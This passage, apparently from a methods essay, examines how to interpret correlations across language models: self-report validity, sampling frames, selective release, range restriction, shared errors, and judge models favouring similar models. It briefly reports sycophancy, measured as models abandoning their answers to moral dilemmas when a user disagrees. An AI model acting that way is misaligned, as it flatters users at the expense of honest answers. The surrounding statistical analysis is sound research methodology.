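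Han and colleagues conclude that models' self-reports do not reliably predict their behaviour. About 24% of the associations between the two were statistically significant, and 52% of those had the predicted sign, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The smaller Llama and Qwen models matched the predicted direction 43% to 50% of the time. Only Qwen3 235B, at 82%, did clearly better than chance.

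The runs provide a weak test of that conclusion. One system prompt was blank and the others were "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions", so none of them should alter a model's values. The questionnaire and the tasks were also separate prompts, so if a model rates itself slightly more agreeable by chance in one run, that can't affect what it does in the tasks. The questionnaire and tasks do share a system prompt and temperature, but the statistical model includes terms that absorb the average effects of both. The remaining variation is largely chance. Even a model that always acted on firm values would show no association, because its values would not differ from run to run.

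Another difficulty is that the predicted directions come from patterns in people. Extraverted people, for example, tend to take more risks. A model that describes itself as extraverted and then plays the card game carefully departs from that pattern, but its play doesn't contradict its self-description.

A second experiment in the same paper gives better evidence because the researchers deliberately changed what the models said about themselves. They told the models to adopt an agreeable persona and compared those runs with runs under the default prompts. They then used the scores to predict whether a run had the persona. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a run had the persona by roughly 37 to 81, depending on the persona's wording. The multiplier for sycophancy, measured by whether a model gave up its answer to a moral dilemma when the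 user disagreed, was between 0.95 and 1.38. A self-regulation persona likewise changed the questionnaire answers but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

This comparison is within models, since each model serves as its own baseline, but it also bears on what the questionnaires measure. *From Prompts to Constructs* draws on the view that a measure is valid only if changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. Here the personas changed the scores but barely affected behaviour on the tasks. Plausibly, the models mainly learned from the personas how to fill in the questionnaires, since the persona texts and the questionnaires use much the same vocabulary. The result covers only two personas, with one task for each, so other values might carry over to behaviour better.

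Some researchers use personas to make one model answer as a sample of many respondents. According to Jung and colleagues, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García et al., 2023) did this by adding randomly chosen persona descriptions to the prompt, and a personality test given this way had high reliability and validity for 8 of 18 models. Each data point was a persona, so the correlations describe how one model's answers vary with the character it plays. Jung and colleagues object that the results may depend on which personas the researchers choose. For instance, a set with a few extreme villains and saints would probably produce stronger correlations than a set of ordinary office workers, even with the same model.

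A correlation across personas cannot show that models which state a value more strongly also act on it more. A study that runs 50 personas on each of 12 models still has a sample of only 12 models.

### What more answers per model can do

Repeated prompts are still worth having, because a noisy score weakens a correlation. The size of the effect depends on reliability, the share of the variance in a score that reflects real differences between models:

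observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

When a score is the average of k runs, its reliability is

R_k = σ²_models / (σ²_models + σ²_runs / k)

where σ²_models is the variance of the models' true scores and σ²_runs is the variance between runs of the same model.

The letter scores that Jung and colleagues published are enough to estimate both. The 16 averages have a standard deviation of about 0.089, and repeated runs of one model typically differ by about 0.083. With a single run per model, about half the variance in sexism scores would therefore be due to chance. The table shows how this noise affects a true correlation of 0.5, on the generous assumption that the questionnaire has no noise. The last column gives the standard deviation, 1/√(n − 1), of the Spearman correlation between two unrelated scores across n = 16 independent models.

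| Runs per model | Reliability of letter score | Expected correlation if the true value is 0.5 | Chance variation with 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.26 |

Going from one run per model to five recovers most of the lost correlation, and another 45 runs add little. The chance variation stays at 0.26 because there are still only 16 models. An analyst who entered the five runs per model as 80 separate rows would get 0.11 from the same formula and might mistake a chance correlation for a firm result.

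Varying the prompts is more informative than repeating them with new seeds. Five runs of the same 48 letter requests don't test other occupations or other kinds of document, and a wider range of tasks would make each average a better summary of a model's behaviour. Averaging over more tasks would also hide more of the differences between contexts, so a researcher interested in consistency within a model should keep the separate scores.

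To learn more about differences between models, a researcher has to test more models. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five personality questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families, partly to find out whether it captures differences between them.

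## Choosing the population and the sampling frame

Testing more models helps only if the added models belong to the population the claim is about. Testing hundreds of small fine-tuned models reveals little about the few large systems that most people use. Claims in safety research usually concern one of five populations, and the available sampling frame differs for each.

| Target population | Available frame | What it leaves out | What a correlation can support |
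|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released by a given date | A list that the researcher compiles from developers' announcements | Models that developers trained but held back | A description of the listed models |
| All models on a public hub or leaderboard | The site's own listing | Closed models, and open models that nobody submitted | A description of the listing, in which every upload counts once |
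| Models weighted by use | Download counts, and whatever usage figures companies publish | Unreported use, including much of the use of closed models | A description of the models people typically encounter |
| Future models | None | Every member | A forecast, which later releases can test |
| Models that a development process could have produced | None, unless somebody repeats the training | Every version that nobody trained | An inference that depends on assumptions about the process |

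The frontier consists of the most capable models of the day, but researchers have no agreed rule for where it ends. One might include every model above a certain amount of training compute, and another might take the best model from each large developer. Researchers should fix the rule before computing the correlation, or they could easily settle on whichever list gives the more striking result.

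The best-documented leaderboard frame is the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, counts 4,576 models on it, with 64 architectures and sizes from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. All are open models. The site stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025 because its creators thought its six benchmarks no longer covered what newer models could do. A correlation from this frame therefore describes the open models of that period. Kearns mentions an earlier factor analysis that started from 3,862 leaderboard entries and kept 591 after removing redundant ones.

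Weighting models by use can change a correlation even when the list of models stays the same. For the six invented models A to F from the first section, the Pearson correlation between ability and safety was 0.68. If model D handles 60% of all conversations, E handles 20%, and the others handle 5% each, weighting the models by these shares lowers the correlation to 0.50. It falls because D, which is fairly capable but scores poorly on safety, gets most of the weight. The weighted correlation is better for claims about what users encounter, and the unweighted one is better for claims about what developers build.

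The last population in the table is a superpopulation, a hypothetical larger set of models that the same development process could have produced. Researchers can rarely draw from one at random, and most developers do not release repeated training runs. The repeated Pythia runs that Trott studied come close to a random draw, because only the random seed changed between runs of the same size. Trott looked for attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, that attend mainly to the preceding token. These heads consistently appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, but among the smallest models they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. A researcher with only one of those runs could not have known that the timing would generalise to the other runs but the layer would not.

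### If every frontier model is in the study

Suppose a researcher tests all twelve frontier models released by a certain date and finds a correlation of −0.4 between capability and a safety score. There is a good argument that this figure needs no confidence interval. In *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) consider an analyst who has data on all 50 US states and asks how an average differs between two groups of them. The analyst knows the answer with certainty, so the standard error should be zero. *Much ado about p* makes the same argument about studies of countries. There are only about 195 countries, so statistical inference makes little sense if a study covers nearly all of them.

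The mathematics of sampling agrees. If a researcher draws m models at random from a population of M, the variance of their average score is

variance = (S² / m) × (1 − m/M)

where S² is the variance of the scores in the population. The second factor is the finite population correction. With ten of the twelve models it equals 1/6, which reduces the standard error to about 41% of its usual size, and with all twelve it is zero. A correlation likewise has no sampling error once every model is in the study. The scores still contain some noise, since another run or another set of questions would change them slightly, but the choice of models adds none.

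This is enough for some purposes. A regulator who wants to know whether the more capable products on sale today refuse fewer dangerous requests can get a complete answer from the twelve models.

Most safety claims are meant to apply beyond the models that already exist. "More capable models are less honest" matters mainly as a claim about the models that developers will build next. Deming and Stephan (1941), in *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*, pointed out that a census describes the past while the inferences concern the future, so for scientific generalisation a census is only a sample. Alexander (2015), in *What’s more general than a whole population?*, reached a similar conclusion about medical studies that include, for instance, every case of a certain cancer in a country. A p-value in such a study implicitly refers to a wider target population, such as future cases, and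 is valid only to the extent that the complete set generalises to that target.

Ecologists face this problem when they interpret correlations. *Accounting for Sampling Error When Inferring Population Synchrony from Time-Series Data* (2014) discusses the correlation between the sizes of an animal population at two sites. If ecologists have observed both sites without error on every date in the study, the correlation is a fixed value, and inference makes sense only with reference to a random process that could have produced other values.

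The census argument and the reply to it are compatible because they answer different questions. Abadie and colleagues object mainly to researchers who report a standard error out of habit, so that their choice of method determines what the study is about. They recommend defining the quantity of interest first. A researcher can report the correlation of −0.4 without an interval to describe the twelve models, but drawing conclusions about the process that produced them requires an interval and an argument that the process is stable enough to have a correlation worth estimating.

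Data from several dates can help with that argument. Gelman (2014) answered a question about inference from a fully observed population by reframing it in terms of variance within and between years. He noted that differences among units in one year are not the same as changes in a unit from year to year. A researcher could similarly compute the correlation among all frontier models separately for 2024, 2025 and 2026. If the three values were 0.6, 0.1 and −0.4, a narrow interval around the 2026 value would be little help in predicting the correlation for 2027.

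A causal claim remains uncertain even after a complete census. In an example from Abadie and colleagues, an economist can observe a state's average earnings under its actual minimum wage but not under a different one. Likewise, nobody can observe how a particular model would have scored if its developer had trained it with half the compute. Abadie and colleagues can calculate a standard error for this uncertainty if the treatment is assigned at random, but developers do not choose their models' sizes at random.

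### Random draws and assumed processes

Survey statisticians have two ways of justifying the step from a sample to a population. Sterba (2009), in *Alternative Model-Based and Design-Based Frameworks for Inference From Samples to Populations*, traces them to a long dispute between Jerzy Neyman and Ronald Fisher. In Neyman's design-based approach, the researcher draws units from a finite population with known probabilities, and these probabilities justify the inference. No assumption about how the scores arose is necessary. (Abadie and colleagues use "design-based" differently, for uncertainty about which units receive a treatment.)

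In Fisher's model-based approach, the researcher instead writes down a process that could have generated the scores, for example

safety scoreᵢ = β₀ + β₁ × capability scoreᵢ + εᵢ

and assumes that the errors εᵢ are independent draws from one normal distribution. All the safety scores that this process could generate make up an infinite hypothetical population, and the inference is about β₀ and β₁. The assumption about the errors does the work that a random draw does in Neyman's approach, so the sample itself need not be random.

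This flexibility requires the researcher to model any important difference between simple random sampling and the way the units entered the sample. Sterba says psychologists often neglect this condition. The difference matters when units come from separate strata or in clusters, or when the chance of selection still depends on the outcome after the model accounts for the predictors. In cross-model studies, model families form clusters, and a developer may well look at a model's safety scores before deciding whether to release it, which could make selection depend on the outcome.

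Most cross-model studies cannot use design-based inference because, as Elliott and Valliant state in *Inference for Nonprobability Samples*, it requires a probability sample. They describe two alternatives. One is to model the scores, as Fisher did. The other is quasi-randomisation, in which the analyst estimates each unit's chance of entering the sample and gives more weight to units that were unlikely to enter. To do this for a leaderboard, a researcher could draw uploads at random from a model hub and compare them with the models that developers submitted.

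Valliant (2015) questions what such a probability means in a sample of volunteers, since some people would never visit the recruiting page, or would not volunteer if they did. Similarly, some developers would never submit a model to a public leaderboard. Giving the submitted models extra weight makes up for the missing ones only if the relation under study is similar in both groups, and the leaderboard's data cannot show whether it is.

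### Whether language models form a population at all

Kearns gives three reasons to suspect that the idea of a population of language models is flawed: companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, the set of models changes quickly, and scale has a dominant influence on scores.

Selective release can do more damage to a correlation than it might seem. Suppose developers train many models whose capability and safety scores follow a normal distribution, each with a standard deviation of 1, and correlate at 0.50. The total of the two scores then has a variance of 3 and their difference has a variance of 1. As long as both scores have the same spread,

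r = (variance of total − variance of difference) / (variance of total + variance of difference)

which gives (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.50. Now suppose developers release only the half of the models with the highest totals. This reduces the variance of the total to about 1.09 and leaves the variance of the difference at 1, so the correlation among released models is 0.09 / 2.09, or about 0.04. A model with a low score on one measure got through only if it had a high score on the other, and this nearly cancels the positive relation. An outside researcher who tested every released model would conclude that capability and safety were unrelated.

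The result depends on what developers select for, which outsiders seldom know. Sterba simulated several kinds of selection from a population with a known regression line. The estimated line was still correct when only units with high values of the predictor entered the sample, but its slope and intercept were both wrong when units entered because of their outcome. The estimated slope of safety on capability should therefore still be correct if companies hold back models only for weak capability, but probably not if they hold back models that fail safety tests.

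A leaderboard can limit some selective reporting. The Open LLM Leaderboard ran the tests itself and made results permanent, so developers could not withdraw disappointing scores. But they could still test models privately and submit only the best ones.

Rapid turnover is mainly a problem for claims about the future. Human test scores also drift, as Kearns acknowledges, but slowly enough that a psychologist's population is much the same when the study appears. The models in a cross-model study may be out of use by then. The study can still accurately describe the models of a stated period, so turnover is more a reason to specify the period than to deny that a population exists.

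Scale is a different kind of problem because people have no equivalent of a parameter count that predicts performance on almost any task. In Kearns's analyses of 19 reasoning tasks across 4,395 models, the first principal component always accounted for more than 73% of the variance. In a typical case, a curve based on the number of parameters explained about 53% of the variation in that component. Two unrelated abilities that both improve with size will therefore correlate in any sample with a wide range of sizes, so the mix of sizes in the sampling frame will partly determine the correlation. The population is still meaningful. Children's test scores depend heavily on age, and researchers record age and account for it. Kearns similarly uses a statistical model in which size influences the underlying capabilities.

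### How the spread of capability changes a correlation

Even when the relation between capability and safety is exactly the same in two populations, the correlation will be lower in the one whose models are more alike in capability. Statisticians call this range restriction. If r is the correlation in the full population and u is the standard deviation of capability in the narrower one divided by that in the full one, the correlation in the narrower population is

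r_restricted = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If capability and safety scores have a correlation of 0.80 and each has a standard deviation of 1, the slope is 0.80 and capability accounts for 0.64 of the variance in safety scores, leaving 0.36 unexplained. If a second study includes only models from the middle of the range, with half the standard deviation in capability, the slope and the unexplained variance stay the same, but the explained variance falls to a quarter of what it was, 0.16. The correlation is then √(0.16 / 0.52), or about 0.55.

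| Spread of capability compared with the original study | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Twice as wide | 0.94 |
| The same | 0.80 |
| Half as wide | 0.55 |
| A quarter as wide | 0.32 |

These rows differ only in which models were sampled, not in anything about the models' safety. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.80 among models of all sizes and 0.55 among frontier models might wrongly report that the link between capability and safety had weakened at the frontier. Comparisons with the 2024 capabilities correlations need the same caution, because those came from models of very different sizes.

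The formula applies to Pearson correlations and assumes a straight-line relation with the same scatter around the line at every level of capability. Benchmark scores often break these assumptions near the top of the scale, where many models score close to 100%. The formula is still a useful check before interpreting a difference between two studies. It requires the standard deviation of capability in both studies, measured on the same scale, so a study should report that figure along with the correlation.

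### A correlation that changes sign

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found a much larger discrepancy between two sets of models from the same leaderboard. They correlated scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with scores on MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about long stories. The Spearman correlation was about +0.50 across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 (95% interval −0.71 to −0.54) in a curated subset of 188. Both benchmarks test capabilities, but correlations with a safety benchmark could also depend this much on which models are included.

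| Models | Number | Correlation between MATH and MuSR |
|---|---|---|
| Full leaderboard | 4,576 | about +0.50 |
| Full leaderboard, controlling for size | 3,502 | +0.32 |
| Curated subset | 188 | −0.635 |
| Curated subset, controlling for size | 188 | −0.625 |
| Subset, 14 to 35 billion parameters | 111 | −0.682 |
| Subset, over 35 billion parameters | 50 | −0.298 |

Model size is an obvious possible explanation for the reversal. Larger models tend to do better on both tests, which produces a positive correlation in a set with many sizes, but 161 of the 188 curated models fall into the two largest size bands. In their introduction, Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size and call it a Simpson's paradox (a relation that changes direction when the data are divided into groups).

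Sha and Zhao's own figures do not support size as a full explanation of the reversal. After controlling for size, the correlation remains positive in the full set and is almost unchanged in the subset. The gap between the two correlations shrinks from 1.14 to 0.95, so size accounts for only about a sixth of it. Range restriction cannot explain the reversal either, because the formula above never changes the sign of a correlation. In their detailed discussion, Sha and Zhao still say that size composition largely explains the reversal, but they add that selection or differences in training style probably contribute to the negative relation within the subset.

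Selection seems likely to have contributed to the reversal. Sha and Zhao say that the subset over-represents well-known models, and a model may become well known because it is exceptional at something. The calculation for selective release shows how strong this effect could be. If two scores correlate at 0.50 across 4,576 models and somebody picks the 188 with the highest totals, the correlation among them will be about −0.43. This is only an illustration, since there is no evidence that anyone chose the subset by total score, but it produces a reversal of roughly the observed size without any effect from the number of parameters.

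It is also unclear how Sha and Zhao arrived at the subset of 188 models. They describe it as all the models with public scores on each subtask. But Kearns obtained subtask scores for 4,395 models on one of the leaderboard's six benchmarks, so the availability of scores alone may not explain the selection.

Sha and Zhao advise anyone choosing between open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters to expect higher MATH scores to go with lower MuSR scores. Their data don't support advice this broad, because the correlation of −0.682 comes from 111 curated models, and a user who considers lesser-known models of the same size is choosing from a different population.

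Some correlations are much less sensitive to the choice of models. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Their scores correlated at 0.96 on the full leaderboard and between 0.88 and 0.97 in seven subpopulations defined by model family, openness or size. A researcher can run the same check on a safety benchmark with little extra work, since the scores already exist. If the correlation keeps its sign and rough size in every reasonable subset, the exact choice of population matters less.

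### When one model is the whole study

A study of a single model has no sample of models, but it may still sample something else. Van Rooyen (2026), in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, works through this for a test first used on people. In the human version, twenty participants heard a vowel at different volumes in background noise, and the researchers tested whether their brain responses varied smoothly or fell into two distinct states. Each participant was a new draw from a population of people, so the results could generalise to other people.

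In the version for language models, the number of clues a text gives about an unnamed concept replaces the volume, and a reading of the model's internal activity replaces the brain recording. A model with fixed weights is one system that always responds to the same input in the same way, and retrained copies of a released model are not available. The variation has to come from the texts, so the unit of the sample is the concept. A positive result would generalise to new concepts of the same kind in that model, but would provide no statistical basis for a claim about other models.

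The census question also applies to the concepts. The planned study uses 91 of the 94 concepts that meet its criteria, so an interval around the result only makes sense for a wider set of concepts that those 94 represent.

The choice of unit can greatly affect error rates. Van Rooyen cites simulations of studies in which both the participants and the stimuli came from larger populations. Tests that treated only the participants as a sample found a nonexistent effect in up to 60% of cases. In a cross-model study, the models correspond to the participants and the benchmark questions to the stimuli. A claim about other models on the same questions requires only a population of models, but a claim about honesty in general also requires a population of questions.

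### Stating the population and the frame

Some recent papers include a warning about their choice of models. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) notes under a table that "Models are not random population draws." This is accurate, but it doesn't tell readers which population the results apply to. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also explain that their models are not representative, so they report how many of the models agree and how each model changes between conditions, neither of which requires a random sample.

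A study that reports a cross-model correlation should name its target population, its sampling frame with a date, the rule for choosing models from that frame, and the assumption behind any wider claim. For the full-leaderboard result on MATH and MuSR, a short statement is enough: "Our target population is openly downloadable language models. We took all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard when it closed on 13 March 2025, which leaves out open models that nobody submitted. Our result applies to later models only if developers continue to train and submit models in much the same way."

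## How models come to resemble one another, and how to measure it

A sampling frame lists models but rarely records how they are related. Some relations are publicly documented, for example by a tag naming the base model that a developer started from. Others, such as training on a competitor's outputs, may be known only within the company.

### Routes of dependence and their public records

| Route | What public records may show | What usually stays hidden |
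|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one base model | The base model's name, as a tag on a hub page | The parent of an untagged model, and the bases of most closed models |
| Merging several models | The names of the ingredients | Their proportions, and the ancestry of each ingredient |
| Successive versions of a product | Names and release dates | Whether the developer continued from the old weights or started again, and any versions it never released |
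| Training on another model's outputs | Announced cases | Unannounced cases, and model-written text that a developer collected from the web by accident |
| Overlapping web corpora | The datasets of fully open projects | Most developers' sources and filters |
| Shared post-training data | Public instruction datasets that a model's documentation names | Data that developers buy from contractors or write themselves |
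| A common developer | The company's name | Shared recipes, internal tests and safety policies |

A model can resemble others for several reasons at once. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of DeepSeek's own model, R1. Assigning the result to a single family, either Qwen or DeepSeek, leaves out its connection to the other.

Hugging Face has the fullest records. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models there and links fine-tuned models to their parents. These family trees vary widely in size and structure, and models in the same family share more traits than models in different families. Further down the trees, documentation tends to be shorter and to be templated or automatically generated.

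Derived models account for a large share of downloads from the hub. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to fine-tuned models, 16% to models with continued pretraining, and 4% to quantised models, which store the same parameters at lower precision. Models at least two derivation steps from their origin account for 7%. The researchers needed four human annotators to fill gaps in the hub's data and documentation, such as whether a model was derived from another.

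Leaderboard records can contain much less information about how models are related. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined 10,019 submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard from 1,663 organisations. Only 16.2% named a base model, so an analyst who read a blank field as "no relatives" would treat many related models as independent. Public records also omit unreleased relatives. The paper cites an earlier finding that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on another platform and released the best one.

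### Agreement on wrong answers

Where records are missing, an analyst can compare the models' answers. Agreement on right answers is not very informative, because any two good models will both be right on most questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* therefore counts only the questions that both models got wrong. The 60% rate of identical wrong answers mentioned earlier is the average for 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where random choice among three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the average was 42%. Random choice would give only 13% there, because most of the questions have ten options.

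The measure can suggest undocumented relations between models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and on those questions they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two. For comparison, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B, which are openly related, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. A safety study that treated text-unicorn and Palmyra as independent models would probably count one model twice.

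Having the same developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where a shared architecture added another 8. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM, where agreement was about 13 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Two strong models from rival companies may therefore share more errors than two weak models from the same company.

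Random choice is a low baseline, however, because models choose some wrong options more often than others. Suppose that on one question 80% of mistaken models choose one wrong option and 10% choose each of the other two. Two unrelated models that both err will then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 66%, which is above the HELM average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead takes its baseline from the other models in the study. For each question, it estimates how often two wrong answers from those models match, and it counts a pair as unusually similar only if the pair agrees more often than that.

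On some questions, nearly every model gives the same wrong answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from roughly that level to 100%, with all 37 models choosing the same wrong answer on one question. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of its 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Shared training text could produce this pattern, but so could misleading questions or mistakes in the answer key.

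### Adjusting agreement for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which other researchers developed for image classifiers. It compares the observed overlap between two models with the overlap that their accuracies alone would produce:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

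Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. In the following invented example, four models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, so c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 for either pair.

| Pair | Both right | Only the first right | Only the second right | Both wrong | c_obs | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and T | 75 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
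| U and V | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0.68 | 0 |

S and T mostly fail on the same questions, while U and V share only as many failures as two unrelated models with the same accuracy would. Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues correct this with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which uses the probability that each model assigns to every option. CAPA computes its chance level as if independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so tempting wrong options can still inflate the score.

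The team applied CAPA to 130 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, dating from 2024 or earlier. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its own band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Leaving out pairs from the same developer excludes many closely related models, but not models trained on another company's outputs. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Shared post-training data would explain this, but the study does not establish the cause.

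### Trees from outputs and tests on weights

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method that geneticists use to reconstruct how populations are related. It treats a fragment of text as a gene and a model's continuation as a variant of that gene. In the recommended procedure, each model continues each of 128 fragments 32 times. The analysis keeps only the first four characters of each continuation, because models divide words into tokens differently. Two models have a similarity of 1 if they produce the same continuations with the same frequencies, and 0 if they have no continuations in common. A standard algorithm then turns the resulting distances into a tree.

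For five Mistral models with known ancestry, the reconstructed tree had the correct branching. Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models. It works on closed models because it needs only their outputs. The algorithm always produces a tree, even when the models' history is not one. A merged model has several parents, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in effect does too, but the algorithm can place each model on only one branch.

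Tests on weights give firmer evidence of direct descent. *Independence Tests for Language Models*, the study of 21 Llama-7B models from the first section, uses the fact that the units in a layer of a neural network can be reordered without changing the network's output. Fine-tuning largely preserves the order of the parent model's units, but models that started from different random weights would have matching orders only by chance. The test compares the similarity of two models' weights before and after shuffling the units of one of them. If shuffling nearly always reduces the similarity, the models very probably share an origin.

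The result does not depend on what data the developers used, so a positive finding is hard to dismiss as a product of shared data. For the same reason, the test cannot detect when two models that started separately learned from the same web pages or the same teacher model. It also requires the models' weights, so outsiders cannot run it on closed models.

### How similar relatives are

Yang and Chen compare several kinds of relative by marking every answer right or wrong and correlating two models' marks across the questions.

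| Relation between the models | Correlation across questions |
|---|---|
| Different base models | about 0.48 |
| A base model and its instruction-tuned version | 0.44 to 0.65 |
| Merges and lightweight fine-tunes from the community | about 0.71 |
| Successive versions from one organisation on one base | about 0.78 |
| Closely related checkpoints (saved copies) from a controlled experiment | about 0.90 |

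The figures come from different datasets and benchmarks, so their order is only a rough guide. The instruction-tuned pairs are the most surprising, since their correlations overlap with those of models that have no known relation. On the same collection of prompts, Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version correlated at 0.44, while models from different providers correlated at 0.33 to 0.50.

These correlations are for single questions, and the correlation between leaderboard scores can be very different. Yang and Chen trained five variants of Qwen2.5 1.5B and tested them on 14,042 questions from MMLU and 1,319 from GSM8K. The variants' marks correlated at 0.90 when all the questions were pooled. But the leaderboard averages the accuracies on each benchmark, so Yang and Chen also estimated the correlation between two variants' averages over new draws of similar questions, which was only 0.46.

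The two calculations give the benchmarks nearly opposite weights. MMLU supplies 91% of the pooled questions. The average score, however, gives both benchmarks equal weight, and accuracy on a short test varies more from one draw of questions to the next. GSM8K therefore accounts for 91% of the variation in the average. The variants correlate at 0.94 on MMLU but only 0.40 on GSM8K, and a simple weighted average comes close to both published figures:

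pooled questions: 0.91 × 0.94 + 0.09 × 0.40 ≈ 0.89

ranked score: 0.09 × 0.94 + 0.91 × 0.40 ≈ 0.45

Even the 0.46 correlation for this family depends on how the questions are drawn. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and drawing whole subjects instead of single questions raises the correlation of the ranked score to 0.92, because MMLU then contributes most of the variation. Anyone who reports how similar two models are should state which score they used and what a new sample would draw, such as single questions or whole subjects.

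### Dependence that family labels miss

Family labels were of little use in a study of estimation problems, such as how much coffee a city drinks in a year. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 such problems. They measured each error in powers of ten, keeping its size and direction. Across the problems, the errors in single answers from two different models correlated at 0.591, compared with 0.906 for two answers from the same model.

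To compare families, the researchers averaged each model's errors on every problem. These averages correlated at 0.833 between models of the same family and 0.825 between models of different families, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). Correlations were somewhat higher between models of the same generation, at 0.871 against 0.824 for other pairs (p = 0.02). The family comparison relies largely on Qwen models, which make up seven of the 15 and must account for nearly all the same-family pairs. A few problems with extreme answers also inflate the correlations, and more robust versions of the overall figure lie between 0.64 and 0.67.

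All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this shared bias explains only a small part of their resemblance. Removing it still left correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. Mistakes in the answer key are not the main cause either, because leaving out 29 suspicious problems changed little. Other possible causes include similar training text and features of the problems themselves, but the study cannot separate them.

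This broadly fits the HELM results, in which agreement was already high and sharing a developer added only 2 points. Grouping models by family captures the small extra resemblance within families but not the larger resemblance among nearly all models.

### Shared mistakes and shared departures from the trend

That common part does not necessarily matter for a cross-model correlation, which uses only each model's total scores. The correlation's precision therefore depends on how many questions each model gets right, and not directly on which ones. Precision falls when related models depart together from the cross-model trend, as with the near-copies of model F in the first section.

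The four models in the error consistency example, which all scored 80, illustrate the difference. Suppose the line through a larger set of models predicts a safety score of 80 for S and T, given their capability, and 68 for U and V. S and T miss nearly the same questions, but both are on the line. U and V are both 12 points above it, although they share no more mistakes than expected by chance. If U and V are related, and related models in the study regularly deviate from the line in the same direction, the second of them adds less information than an unrelated model would.

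A weakness that affects all models equally doesn't change the correlation. If every model fails the same ten questions, all the safety scores drop by the same amount and the fitted line moves down with them. Similarly, in Yang and Chen's statistical model, the difficulty that all models share cancels out of any comparison between two of them. The 0.591 in the estimation study is therefore not by itself a reason to distrust a cross-model correlation.

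Common influences matter if they affect some models more than others. For example, if several developers trained on the outputs of one very cautious model, their models' safety scores would all rise, but the models would still be counted as separate families. A common influence also limits claims about models with a different history. A correlation might exist only because all current developers train on much the same web text, and comparing current models could not reveal that.

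Shared mistakes can also cause shared departures when a test is short. With 100 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and an easy draw of questions would raise S and T together. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points and the effect hardly matters.

A more serious problem arises when another model marks the answers. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5 72B judge free-text answers without access to the correct ones. It accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. If a Qwen model judged a safety benchmark, this bias could place the whole Qwen family above the trend even if its models were no safer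 than others.

### Checking the residuals

In an invented example, a study covers eight models from four families, and the best-fitting line is safety = 30 + 0.5 × capability. A model's residual is how far its safety score is above (+) or below (−) the line.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Predicted safety | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 40 | 56 | 50 | +6 |
| K2 | 60 | 64 | 60 | +4 |
| L1 | 50 | 50 | 55 | −5 |
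| L2 | 70 | 59 | 65 | −6 |
| M1 | 60 | 54 | 60 | −6 |
| M2 | 80 | 68 | 70 | −2 |
| N1 | 70 | 70 | 65 | +5 |
| N2 | 90 | 79 | 75 | +4 |

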